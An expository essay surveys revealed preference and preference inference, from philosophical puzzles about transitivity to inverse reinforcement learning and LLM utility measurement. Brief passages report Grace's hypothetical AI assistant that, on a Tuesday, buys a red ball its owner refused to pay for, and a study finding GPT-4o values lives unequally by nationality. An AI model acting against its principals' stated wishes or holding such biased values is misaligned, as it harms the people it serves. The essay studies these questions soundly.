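Filipović objects that we often can't tell what counts as a justifier. In his variation on the story, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. If he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. His choices form the same cycle as before. To know whether feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two outcomes, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. Filipović argues that we can't establish this without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the two outcomes as different. And if feeling silly is a good enough reason, it's hard to explain why Herb's hatred of certain pairings isn't.

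In 1996, James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean with a test based on Maurice's own attitudes. As Mamou describes it, the test is whether Maurice prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering. If he does, he cares about what he is turning down, and his circle of choices is rational. If he hasn't noticed the circle, or has noticed but doesn't care how the options are related, his preferences are irrational.

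Maurice can't face exactly this choice, because the offer of mountaineering would make staying at home cowardly, but he can face one close to it. Suppose he knows that a friend is about to phone and invite him mountaineering. If he answers, he will feel obliged to go, but if he lets the phone ring, he will spend the week at home without having refused anything. Given his ranking, he should let it ring, unless he thinks that is cowardly too. If he is happy to take the call, we have some reason to doubt his explanation.

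Mamou thinks people with reasonable preferences can fail Dreier's test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because being in Italy makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her ranking, from best to worst, is therefore Rome when she could have gone mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome when she could have stayed at home. The test treats staying at home as a different outcome depending on what she turned down, and she fails it because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home in every case. In her case, the outcome that needs to be divided this way is visiting Rome.

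Mamou also argues that the test can pass people for the wrong reason. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she enjoys being spared the homesickness so much that she prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. She passes, although her choices come from how she feels about Rome. This example is less convincing, because Alanis does care about what she turned down when she stays at home. That is enough to remove the circle, so it isn't clear why Dreier should mind that her choices also have another explanation. Mauricette is the bigger problem. To handle her, we would have to ask about every option paired with every alternative, and Mamou thinks it implausible to expect people to settle all those imaginary comparisons before they can count as rational.

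Mamou's own answer is that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision captures what is relevant to the agent. We therefore can't use the theory to judge whether a description is legitimate, and we need a separate theory of which objects matter to an agent and how she represents them. He believes a moderate Humean can accept this, because limiting how we describe Maurice's options doesn't limit what Maurice may want.

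This fits Maurice well, since cowardice is relevant to him. Its implications for Herb are less clear. He wants only a higher return, which suggests that the pairings are irrelevant, but he also has strong feelings about them. If those feelings make the pairings relevant, the theory permits his preferences after all. An observer who sees only that Herb picks Volkswagen over Fiat can't tell how he represents the choice.

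Philip Pettit, whose 1991 discussion Mamou also covers, thinks decision theory can't settle by itself which outcomes are the same. In his view, people want things because of the properties those things have. For example, John may want to go to the cinema because he would enjoy the film, but also want not to go because it would disappoint his mother. A theory that includes only his attitude to "going to the cinema" leaves out both reasons. Pettit concludes that we have to rely on our everyday ways of explaining people's behavior to settle which outcomes are the same. Mamou finds his argument for this conclusion unconvincing.

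Filipović thinks that Broome, Dreier and Mamou all fail, and suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity applies only to some kinds of decision. We could then say that Herb is irrational, because transitivity applies to someone who only wants to make money, but that Maurice does nothing wrong by violating it. However, an observer who found a circle would have to know what kind of decision it was, rather than how to describe the outcomes, before calling it a mistake.

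### Treating indifference as sameness

In *When x Becomes x′*, the economist Marek Hudík treats two options as the same for someone if they match in every feature she pays attention to. If they had to match in every feature, no two options would ever be the same, because two things always differ in place or time. Her beliefs also matter, so two paintings that look identical are different options for a buyer who thinks one of them is a forgery.

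He writes each option as a row of numbers, one for each feature the person perceives. A matrix R, with ones and zeros along its diagonal, keeps the features she attends to and turns the rest into zeros. Two options x′ and x″ are the same for her exactly when

x′R = x″R.

Suppose we describe a walk home by its route, the result of a coin toss and the day. On Monday the coin lands heads and someone walks through the park. On Tuesday it lands tails and she walks through the park again. If she attends only to the route, the two walks are the same option. If she also attends to the coin, they are different options.

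Hudík concludes that being indifferent between two options just means seeing them as the same, so an agent strictly prefers one of any two options it sees as different. An observer who thinks a person is indifferent has merely noticed a difference that the person ignores.

That seems right for identical tins of soup but wrong for many other cases. Machina's mother can tell her children apart and cares a great deal about each, but she is indifferent about which one gets the treat. Someone choosing between two flats may notice that one has more light and the other a shorter commute, and judge that these advantages balance exactly. A small reduction in either rent would then decide the matter, even though she was paying attention to all the differences.

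In another of Hudík's examples, a person is indifferent between 100 and 101 grams of sugar, and between 101 and 102, but prefers 102 to 100. If his size categories were fixed, 101 grams would share a category with both 100 and 102, so all three amounts would be in the same category and he couldn't prefer 102 to 100. He must therefore sort the amounts differently depending on which two he is comparing. That is plausible for sugar, since people can't see very small differences. But an observer who may assume new categories for every menu can again explain any choices.

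Hudík's approach, like Sen's last apple, suggests that an apparent inconsistency may come from how the observer sorts the options. The students who valued a coffee mug more once they had it may be another example. Most economists see this as a bias, but Hudík's model treats owned and unowned mugs as different options. We can't tell from the choices alone which account is right.

### Too coarse or too fine

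The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this is a serious problem for any attempt to infer values from choices. His *Objects of revealed preference* describes someone who takes an apple when she could have taken a banana. As with Ana, liking apples is only one possible explanation. Her preference might even be for something as specific as taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana.

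If we describe outcomes coarsely, we decide in advance what an agent can care about. Economists often assume that people care only about bundles of goods, which rules out caring about what they leave for others or where they are when they choose. Schwarz argues that because real people do care about such things, the resulting utility functions often misrepresent their values. If we describe outcomes finely enough to avoid prejudging what the agent cares about, no option appears in two different choices, so we have nothing to compare. Schwarz says he knows of no good solution.

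The problem is less severe for someone who only wants to predict choices. If the first walker chooses the park on 100 evenings, we can explain them all with one preference for the park. If we include the date in the description, we need 100 separate preferences, and they give us no reason to expect either choice on the next evening. We have good reason to use the simpler description until it makes a wrong prediction.

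We still don't know what she values, though. She may like trees, dislike traffic, or want to avoid a neighbour who lives on the street, and any of these would explain why she has taken the park so far. We can separate these explanations by finding evenings when they predict different routes. If she takes the street on a Sunday when there is no traffic, she was probably avoiding the traffic. If she still takes the park, we can wait until the neighbour is on holiday. Each comparison assumes that nothing else she cares about has changed, so we can replace a coarse description with a better one, but we always start with some assumptions.

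### Histories and states of the world

Researchers who study advanced AI have had much the same dispute over *coherence arguments*, which try to show that an agent should act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. As Rohin Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the claim is that any other agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from this that sufficiently optimised agents should appear coherent to us.

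Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can assign the highest utility to the entire history of the world in which the agent behaves that way. So even if we know that an AI system maximises a utility function, we can't infer that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense. Broome found the same problem with transitivity, using holidays as the outcomes rather than entire histories.

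Richard Ngo examined the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has, but if it cares about whole histories, it may have wanted the round trip itself.

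Ngo points out that the theorems behind coherence arguments don't require an agent to care about any particular kind of outcome. They concern an agent's preferences at a single moment between every possible pair of gambles, including gambles it will never face. Those hypothetical preferences might contradict each other, even when the outcomes are whole histories. But only one history happens, so an observer never sees the choices that would reveal the contradiction.

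Yudkowsky uses this kind of round trip as an example of incoherence, so he presumably has in mind utilities over *states*, meaning how the world is at a single instant. Ngo objects that this rules out many reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single instant that contains enough information to tell whether she succeeded. Ngo credits Shah with the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest.

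States don't solve the problem of recurrence either. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, it is slightly older and has new memories, so it is in a different state from when it left. Most of us would call someone inconsistent if she refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, but by then she remembers refusing the first one, and no coherence requirement rules out caring about that. Ngo concludes that we can call behaviour incoherent only relative to the features that people consider important. He would rather ask whether an agent is goal-directed, which he accepts is subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions, by states and by histories, were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

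One response to Shah and Ngo is to group histories, counting two as the same outcome if no optimising process in our world, such as a company improving its product, is likely to distinguish between them. Suppose an agent twitches in a random sequence. Nothing is likely to select for that exact sequence over another random one, so both belong to the same group, and no utility function over the groups can favour only the twitches that occurred. The claim that optimised agents will appear coherent is then no longer trivially true.

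This grouping plays the same role for AI as Broome's principle does for Maurice, but it is based on facts about what shapes agents rather than on what it is rational to want. Critics can reply that the argument now rests mostly on those facts, and that we could argue from them directly without mentioning coherence. The grouping may also be too coarse for finding out what a particular agent values. If nobody training a delivery robot cared whether it went through the park or along the street, both routes would count as one outcome, even if the robot had come to prefer the park.

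Katja Grace (2021) accepts in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour could be coherent, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. An agent can look coherent from the outside and still have conflicting preferences inside, which may give it a reason to change. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, but will probably settle the argument eventually and drive off.

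Her AI example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one deal to the next, both it and the people who built it have a reason to correct this.

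Grace expects such corrections to be small. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls. She therefore guesses that pressure towards coherence usually makes agents more goal-directed as well. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent. It may not apply at all to a system that has habits but nothing like preferences.

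The pressure also won't remove every strange distinction. Grace considers an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. The agent has no conflict to resolve, because for it a red ball on a Tuesday is a different outcome. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, she has a reason to change its preferences even though the agent doesn't.

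## Romeo's false belief and Armstrong's button presser: choices made in error

Romeo finds Juliet lying in a tomb, thinks she is dead, and drinks poison. She has only taken a sleeping potion and would have woken up if he had waited. Because he chose death when a life with Juliet was available, the basic rule of revealed preference wrongly implies that he ranked death at least as high as that life. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the case in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* to argue that choices can't reveal preferences by themselves, because they also depend on beliefs.

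Describing the outcomes more finely, which made sense of Maurice's holiday choices, wouldn't help here, because "dying" and "living with Juliet" already cover what Romeo cared about. He just didn't know that he could still live with her.

### One choice, several unknowns

A person's choice depends on what she wants, what she expects each option to lead to, and how she decides between them, but an observer sees only the choice. Suppose Ana values a real apple at 3, a banana at 2 and a wax apple at 0, and takes whichever option has the higher expected value. If she thinks the apple has probability p of being wax, its expected value to her is 3(1 − p), so she takes the banana whenever p is above 1/3. An observer who sees her take the banana can't tell whether she prefers bananas or suspects the apple is wax. She might also prefer apples, believe this one is real, and pick up the banana by mistake.

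If we know what someone wants and how she decides, we can sometimes work out what she believes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of ways to infer preferences from sequences of choices, mention a study of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, as is presumably true, and limited the form the players' beliefs could take. They could then infer from the direction of each player's serves how that player thought direction affected the chance of winning. Shakespeare tells us what Romeo believed, so we can infer that he preferred death to life without Juliet.

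### States of mind or patterns of choice?

Romeo's case is mainly a problem for *behaviourists*, who think preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. For them, saying that Ana prefers apples to bananas just means that she would take an apple in certain circumstances where she could have had a banana. *Mentalists* think her preference is a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes her to take the apple.

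Hausman, a mentalist, takes a preference to be a "total subjective comparative evaluation", which ranks one alternative against another in light of everything the agent considers relevant. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) recommends abandoning the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders began with a legitimate worry about whether economics is testable, but wrongly concluded that economists shouldn't refer to subjective states.

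Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a version of mentalism that makes few claims about psychology. They define a mental state by its causal role (what produces it and what it leads to) and leave open what in the brain plays that role. An economist can then say that Ana prefers apples without knowing how her brain works. Being able to ignore neuroscience, one of the attractions of behaviourism, is therefore no longer a reason to choose it over mentalism.

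*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that an observer needs to know something about an agent's beliefs, but only to describe her options. The description should fit what she believes about her possible actions and their consequences. It should also include any feature that would change her choice if she thought it was present or absent. On this account, Romeo's options were death and life without Juliet, and his choice correctly reveals that he preferred death. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism about options, and thinks we can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in behaviour.

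Schwarz isn't sure what it means for a description to fit the agent's beliefs. Suppose someone knows that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which, and takes the petrol. "Taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seem to fit her beliefs, since she knows she can do either. Yet an observer who described her options that way would conclude that she prefers petrol. Thoma could answer that the description must also match her belief about which cup is which, so we should describe her as taking what she thinks is water.

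That answer works only if the belief is firm. If Ana merely suspects that the apple is wax, we can't describe her option as either "taking an apple" or "taking a wax apple". Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty instead describes an option by its outcome in each possible state of the world.

| | If the object is an apple | If the object is wax |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the thing that looks like an apple | apple | wax apple |
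| Taking the banana | banana | banana |
| Nothing Ana can do | apple | banana |

Ana can't choose the last list, even though it makes sense. Schwarz points out that to know which lists are real options, we have to describe each act in a way that works in every state, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". Sometimes there may be no such description. Ana might think there is a tiny chance that her arms have just become paralysed, and in that state she couldn't take the thing that looks like an apple either. Schwarz thinks neither Hausman nor Thoma has an answer to this problem.

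Another objection is that Thoma's rule reintroduces motives. Romeo presumably also believed that the tomb was dark, but we leave that out of the description of his options because it made no difference to him. The obvious explanation is that he cared about Juliet and not about the darkness. If so, to describe his options correctly we have to find out what he cared about, which is the information a behaviourist hoped to do without. Thoma can reply that we need to know only *that* a feature changes the choice, not why. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why some beliefs matter and others don't.

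Behaviourists have a more general problem with explanation. If Ana's preference for apples is only her pattern of choosing them, then saying she took an apple because she prefers apples looks circular, and it doesn't name a cause. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that both complaints rest on a view of explanation that behaviourists should reject. On the *unificationist* view, we explain events by showing that many of them fit a few general patterns, so a single ranking that covers thousands of purchases explains them whether or not it causes any of them.

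Economists often also want to identify causes. Someone who takes coffee over tea will usually also take a coin flip for coffee over a coin flip for tea. Suppose we jog his elbow so that he picks up the tea. If his first choice caused the second, he should now take the coin flip for tea. But we have no reason to expect that, because we haven't changed whatever made him like coffee. A much more natural explanation is that one preference causes both choices.

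A behaviourist can say instead that circumstances cause choices, and count the agent's expectations among the circumstances. The philosopher Francesco Guala gives an example of what this leaves out. Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like a fair but believes that nobody else will contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't contribute even if everyone else did. The behaviourist can describe the difference, since Tony would give if he expected others to. But Tony also regrets that the fair won't happen, and even before we see his neighbours give anything, his regret is evidence of what he would do if they did. This is easier to understand if his regret and his choices come from the same state of mind than if his preference is only a pattern in choices, some of which he hasn't made yet.

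The mentalists seem to have the stronger position, at least for anyone who wants to know what a person values. But the dispute has limited practical importance. Even Thoma's observer has to know what Romeo believed, so neither side thinks we could learn his preferences from the choice alone.

### Someone who gets everything backwards

Romeo would have put the poison down if he had seen Juliet breathing. But more information wouldn't help the person Rubinstein and Salant imagine, who consistently chooses whatever makes him least happy.

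Suppose an apple would give a man 3 units of happiness, a banana 2 and a pear 1. He takes the pear when all three are available, and the banana when he can have only an apple or a banana, so each time he picks the fruit that would make him least happy. Another man who likes pears best and apples least, and who chooses well, would make the same choices. The first man knows what each fruit would be like, so he has no false belief to correct.

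Savage's small bonus doesn't expose him either. If money makes him happier, he will avoid it, so of two identical pears he will take the one without a cent taped to it. An observer would find that strange only because she assumes that people like money. If she assumes nothing about what he wants, she can just as well conclude that he dislikes money.

Mistakes like his matter to economists who judge policies, because they regard a change as an obvious improvement if everybody prefers it. In a town full of people like him, a change that everybody would choose would make everybody less happy. Rubinstein and Salant argue that this standard is appealing because people read preferences as states of mind, even when economists have inferred them from behaviour.

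### Armstrong's button presser

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a simpler agent in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent, H, can press button 0 or button 1, and an outsider can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing button 0 every turn and switches buttons each time the outsider presses X, until it shuts off. That is H's entire program, so we have a complete description of its behavior.

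Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. Armstrong considers three things H might want.

| What H wants | How often it gets it | What pressing X amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| To press button 0 | 6 turns in 10 | coercive brain surgery |
| To press button 1 | 4 turns in 10 | freeing H from annoying social obligations |
| To press button 0 before the signal and button 1 after it | 10 turns in 10 | changing which button gives H pleasure |

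Each possible preference comes with a different account of how H decides. If H wants to press button 0, it acts rationally until an outsider interferes. If it wants to press button 1, something holds it back until the outsider releases it. If its wants change with the signal, it is rational throughout. That doesn't make the last account more likely, because we can make any agent look perfectly rational by choosing its wants to match what it does.

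Several readers objected that H doesn't want anything. One compared it with a pen with a button that retracts the tip, since nobody asks what a pen values. Another thought that even a thermostat is a better candidate for wanting something, because it has an adjustable temperature setting and acts to bring the room to that temperature. Armstrong replied that many human values behave like H, shifting with considerations that may or may not be relevant to them.

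The reader with the pen suggested that we should talk about rewards only if an agent works by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the action whose result it scores highest, as a chess computer does. Looking inside such an agent would give us more evidence than its behaviour does, but it still might not be enough. Armstrong asks whether a chess program that always protects its bishops wants to keep them, or wants to win and has a bug that makes it overvalue bishops. We could read the number the program assigns to a bishop and still not know whether it was a goal or a mistake.

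### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general result. They use three terms:

- A *policy*, π, specifies what the agent does in every possible situation.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1, according to how much the agent wants it.
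- A *planner*, p, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's reasoning, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R fit an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has to find the right pair, but every reward function belongs to a pair that fits, because we can combine any R with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π.

Some of the pairs that fit are especially easy to construct.

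| How the agent decides | What the agent wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Whatever it does scores 1, and anything else scores 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Whatever it does scores −1, and anything else scores 0 |
| Follows π regardless of the reward | Nothing, since every action scores 0 |
| The reverse of how it really decides | The opposite of what it really wants |

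The reversed planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) fits the observed policy π, so does (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy chooser is an example. Someone who wants happiness and decides backwards behaves just like someone who wants misery and decides well.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's full policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, and the ambiguity remains.

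Not knowing what someone values could also lead an assistant to choose badly for them. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two actions for Ana, and knows only that she scores each between −1 and 1. If it picks one, that one may be worth −1 to her and the other 1, a loss of 2. If it flips a coin, its expected loss could still be 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its expected loss at least half the largest loss possible.

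### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can describe each of the first three pairs in the table by taking a program for the policy and adding a few lines, such as "give one point for whatever the policy does". Those pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair could be, yet we can't learn anything from them about what the agent values. The reversed pair needs only a couple more minus signs than the true one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

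The argument depends somewhat on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible code, but only if they already knew the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the true pair for a human is considerably more complex than the uninformative ones, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this effect for each product. People also disagree about what is irrational. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's test of expected utility theory, they disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

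This part is a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Simplicity would help identify the true pair only if that pair were clearly simpler than its rivals, and it can't be clearly simpler than its reverse.

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that we can't learn them from observation alone.

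Suppose we make only the weak assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This rules out the reversed pairs, because someone who does better than chance by one reward function does worse than chance by its opposite. It also rules out the agent that wants nothing. We would need a further assumption to rule out the agent that wants exactly whatever it does. The weak assumption would also be false of the man who always makes himself unhappy.

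### What inverse reinforcement learning assumes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would lead to it. This is useful when nobody can write a good reward function by hand, as with cleaning a table. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and used it to recommend routes that were 16 to 24 per cent better on a global measure of quality.

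These methods get an answer by assuming a planner. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a new state s′ with some probability. It values each action by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what it expects to follow. If we write this total as Q(s, a), the agent either always takes the action with the highest Q or takes each action with a probability proportional to

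e^(Q(s, a)/σ),

where σ is the amount of noise. This is the logit formula for noisy choice, applied to sequences of actions. Economists who study *dynamic discrete choice* use the same formula, but they attribute the variation to things that the agent can see and the observer can't.

An agent in this model makes only random mistakes, and makes serious ones less often than minor ones. A person who makes the same mistake every time will therefore look as if she wants the result. Economists also often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. An observer who assumed this about Romeo would conclude that he preferred death to Juliet.

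*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adds that the inferred reward can be very sensitive to such errors. It proposes learning how people behave from cases where their reward function is already known, then applying the result to new cases. This is probably better than guessing a planner, but it still requires someone to specify what people wanted in the first set of cases, and it requires people in the new cases to make decisions in the same way.

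Another approach is to watch someone learn. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. At first she puts the cricket in her mouth and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that people learn to get what they want, we can learn more about what she wants from the change than from any one choice.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this idea formally. Knowing that the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero as it learns isn't enough to infer all its preferences, because someone who soon settles on apples may never show whether she prefers bananas to pears. If the agent follows the noisy formula above, we can bound the error in the inferred reward using how often the agent visited each state. But an agent could follow that formula perfectly only if it already knew how much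 everything was worth to it, which doesn't sound much like a human learner.

### What stays ambiguous for a perfectly rational agent

Suppose now that the agent is rational and the observer knows what it believes and how much it discounts the future. One harmless ambiguity is that adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. A more serious one is that if an agent always takes the best action, a reward function that scores every action equally fits anything it does, just as a ranking with every fruit tied fits any choice of fruit.

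Researchers have to exclude such answers by adding conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) suggests penalising reward functions that make actions nobody took look as good as the ones people did take. The method then selects the reward function under which the observed people outperform some bad policy by the widest margin. The observer has to know, or assume, that the policy is bad.

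Noisy choices contain more information, because their frequencies show how far apart the actions are in value. But they still leave a harmful ambiguity. Suppose Ana can walk home along the street or take a path through a park. Here are two reward functions for her.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the street | 2 | 2 |
| Setting off along the path | 0 | 3 |
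| Walking through the park | 3 | 0 |

If we ignore discounting, both functions make the path through the park worth 3 in total and the street worth 2, so both predict that she will take the path more often than the street. Suppose builders then close the park and divert the path straight to her house. If the first function is right, the path is now worth 0 and she will prefer the street, but if the second is right, the path is still worth 3 and she will keep using it.

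Researchers call this *reward shaping*. We can give every state s any number h(s) we like and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h(s′)) − h(s),

where β is the discount factor. Whatever we add when the agent arrives in a state, we subtract again when it leaves, so no comparison between its actions changes. In Ana's case, h is 3 for the park and 0 everywhere else.

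*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour identifies the reward only up to shaping of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where we can also freely change the rewards in situations the agent has no chance of reaching. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula that gives exactly one reward function for each way of assigning values to the states. With ten states and three actions in each, for example, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities, which leaves ten numbers undetermined.

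Rawat and Rust point out that we can always fit noisy choices perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. The resulting reward function is close to that of Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that wants whatever it does. It explains past behaviour as well as the true reward function would, but can fail as soon as the environment changes.

One remedy is to assume we know the reward of one action in every state, for example that doing nothing is always worth zero. This supplies the ten missing numbers, but Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the fit.

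Changing the environment and watching the agent again is safer. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if we see the same agent in two environments that work differently enough, we can identify its rewards up to a constant. Closing the park is such a change, and would let us tell which of the two reward functions was Ana's. Changing the environment doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the man who chooses unhappiness behaves, in every environment, like someone who wants it.

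Sometimes an observer doesn't need to find the true reward function, because every candidate leads to the same prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this idea to agents whose beliefs about the world we can't fully identify either. It analyses which actions an AI system might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain.

### Learning from uncertain decisions

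Uncertainty can make an agent's preferences easier to infer from its choices. Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test comes back negative, nobody would quarantine her, so we learn nothing about the official's values from the decision. If she has some symptoms and hasn't been tested, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

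The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and sending home someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating the patient has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and sending him home has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treatment has the lower expected loss when q is greater than c, so a doctor who minimises expected loss uses c as the threshold for treatment.

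Suppose she treats a patient with a 12 per cent risk and sends home one with an 8 per cent risk. Then c is between 0.08 and 0.12. If it is 0.1, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Her decisions about patients who certainly are or certainly aren't having a heart attack wouldn't help us estimate c, however many she made. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions we need for the estimate depends on how many patients fall near the threshold, and that halving the error takes about twice as many decisions.

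The method also works for some kinds of irrationality. For example, the doctor may ignore one of the test results. If we know which one, and she does as well as she can with the rest, we can still find c. Under further conditions, we can find c even if we don't know which result she ignores.

But Laidlaw and Russell make two assumptions that matter here. The first is that the right decision is always better for the doctor than the wrong one, which excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die but keeps saving them by mistake. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and it is reasonable for doctors.

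The other assumption is that the doctor knows the true probabilities. Suppose her threshold is 10 per cent, but she overestimates every small risk by a factor of two. She will treat patients whose real risk is 5 per cent, and we will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it nine times as bad. We could catch this error by asking her to write down her risk estimate before each decision.

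## Language models asked to choose between two outcomes

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is in some ways well suited to these methods. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, reverse the order of the options, and start a new conversation each time so that it has no memory of its earlier answers. It is less clear whether its answers show what it values, or whether it values anything.

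### The usual procedure

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models in the following way.

1. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. They put two outcomes in a prompt, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".
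3. They asked again with the outcomes swapped, usually ten times in each order, because a model's answers are partly random.
4. They pooled the 20 answers. If a model chose the fall in poverty 17 times, its frequency was 85 per cent.
5. They fitted a random utility model to the frequencies. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, favouring pairs that seemed close in utility and outcomes they had rarely compared.
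6. They used the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices on pairs they had held back.

In their random utility model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one. Unlike the logit form, this lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others.

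The fitted utilities predicted choices better for more capable models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular. Translating the questions, changing the labels or asking in the middle of a programming task made little difference to the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict utilities from the models' internal activity. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that it affects their choices.

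"Utility Engineering" concluded that value systems have emerged in language models, including some disturbing ones. For example, it calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a) American lives. Increasing the difference between the two b values by 0.7a about doubles this rate, so modest errors in the fitted utilities can change it a great deal.

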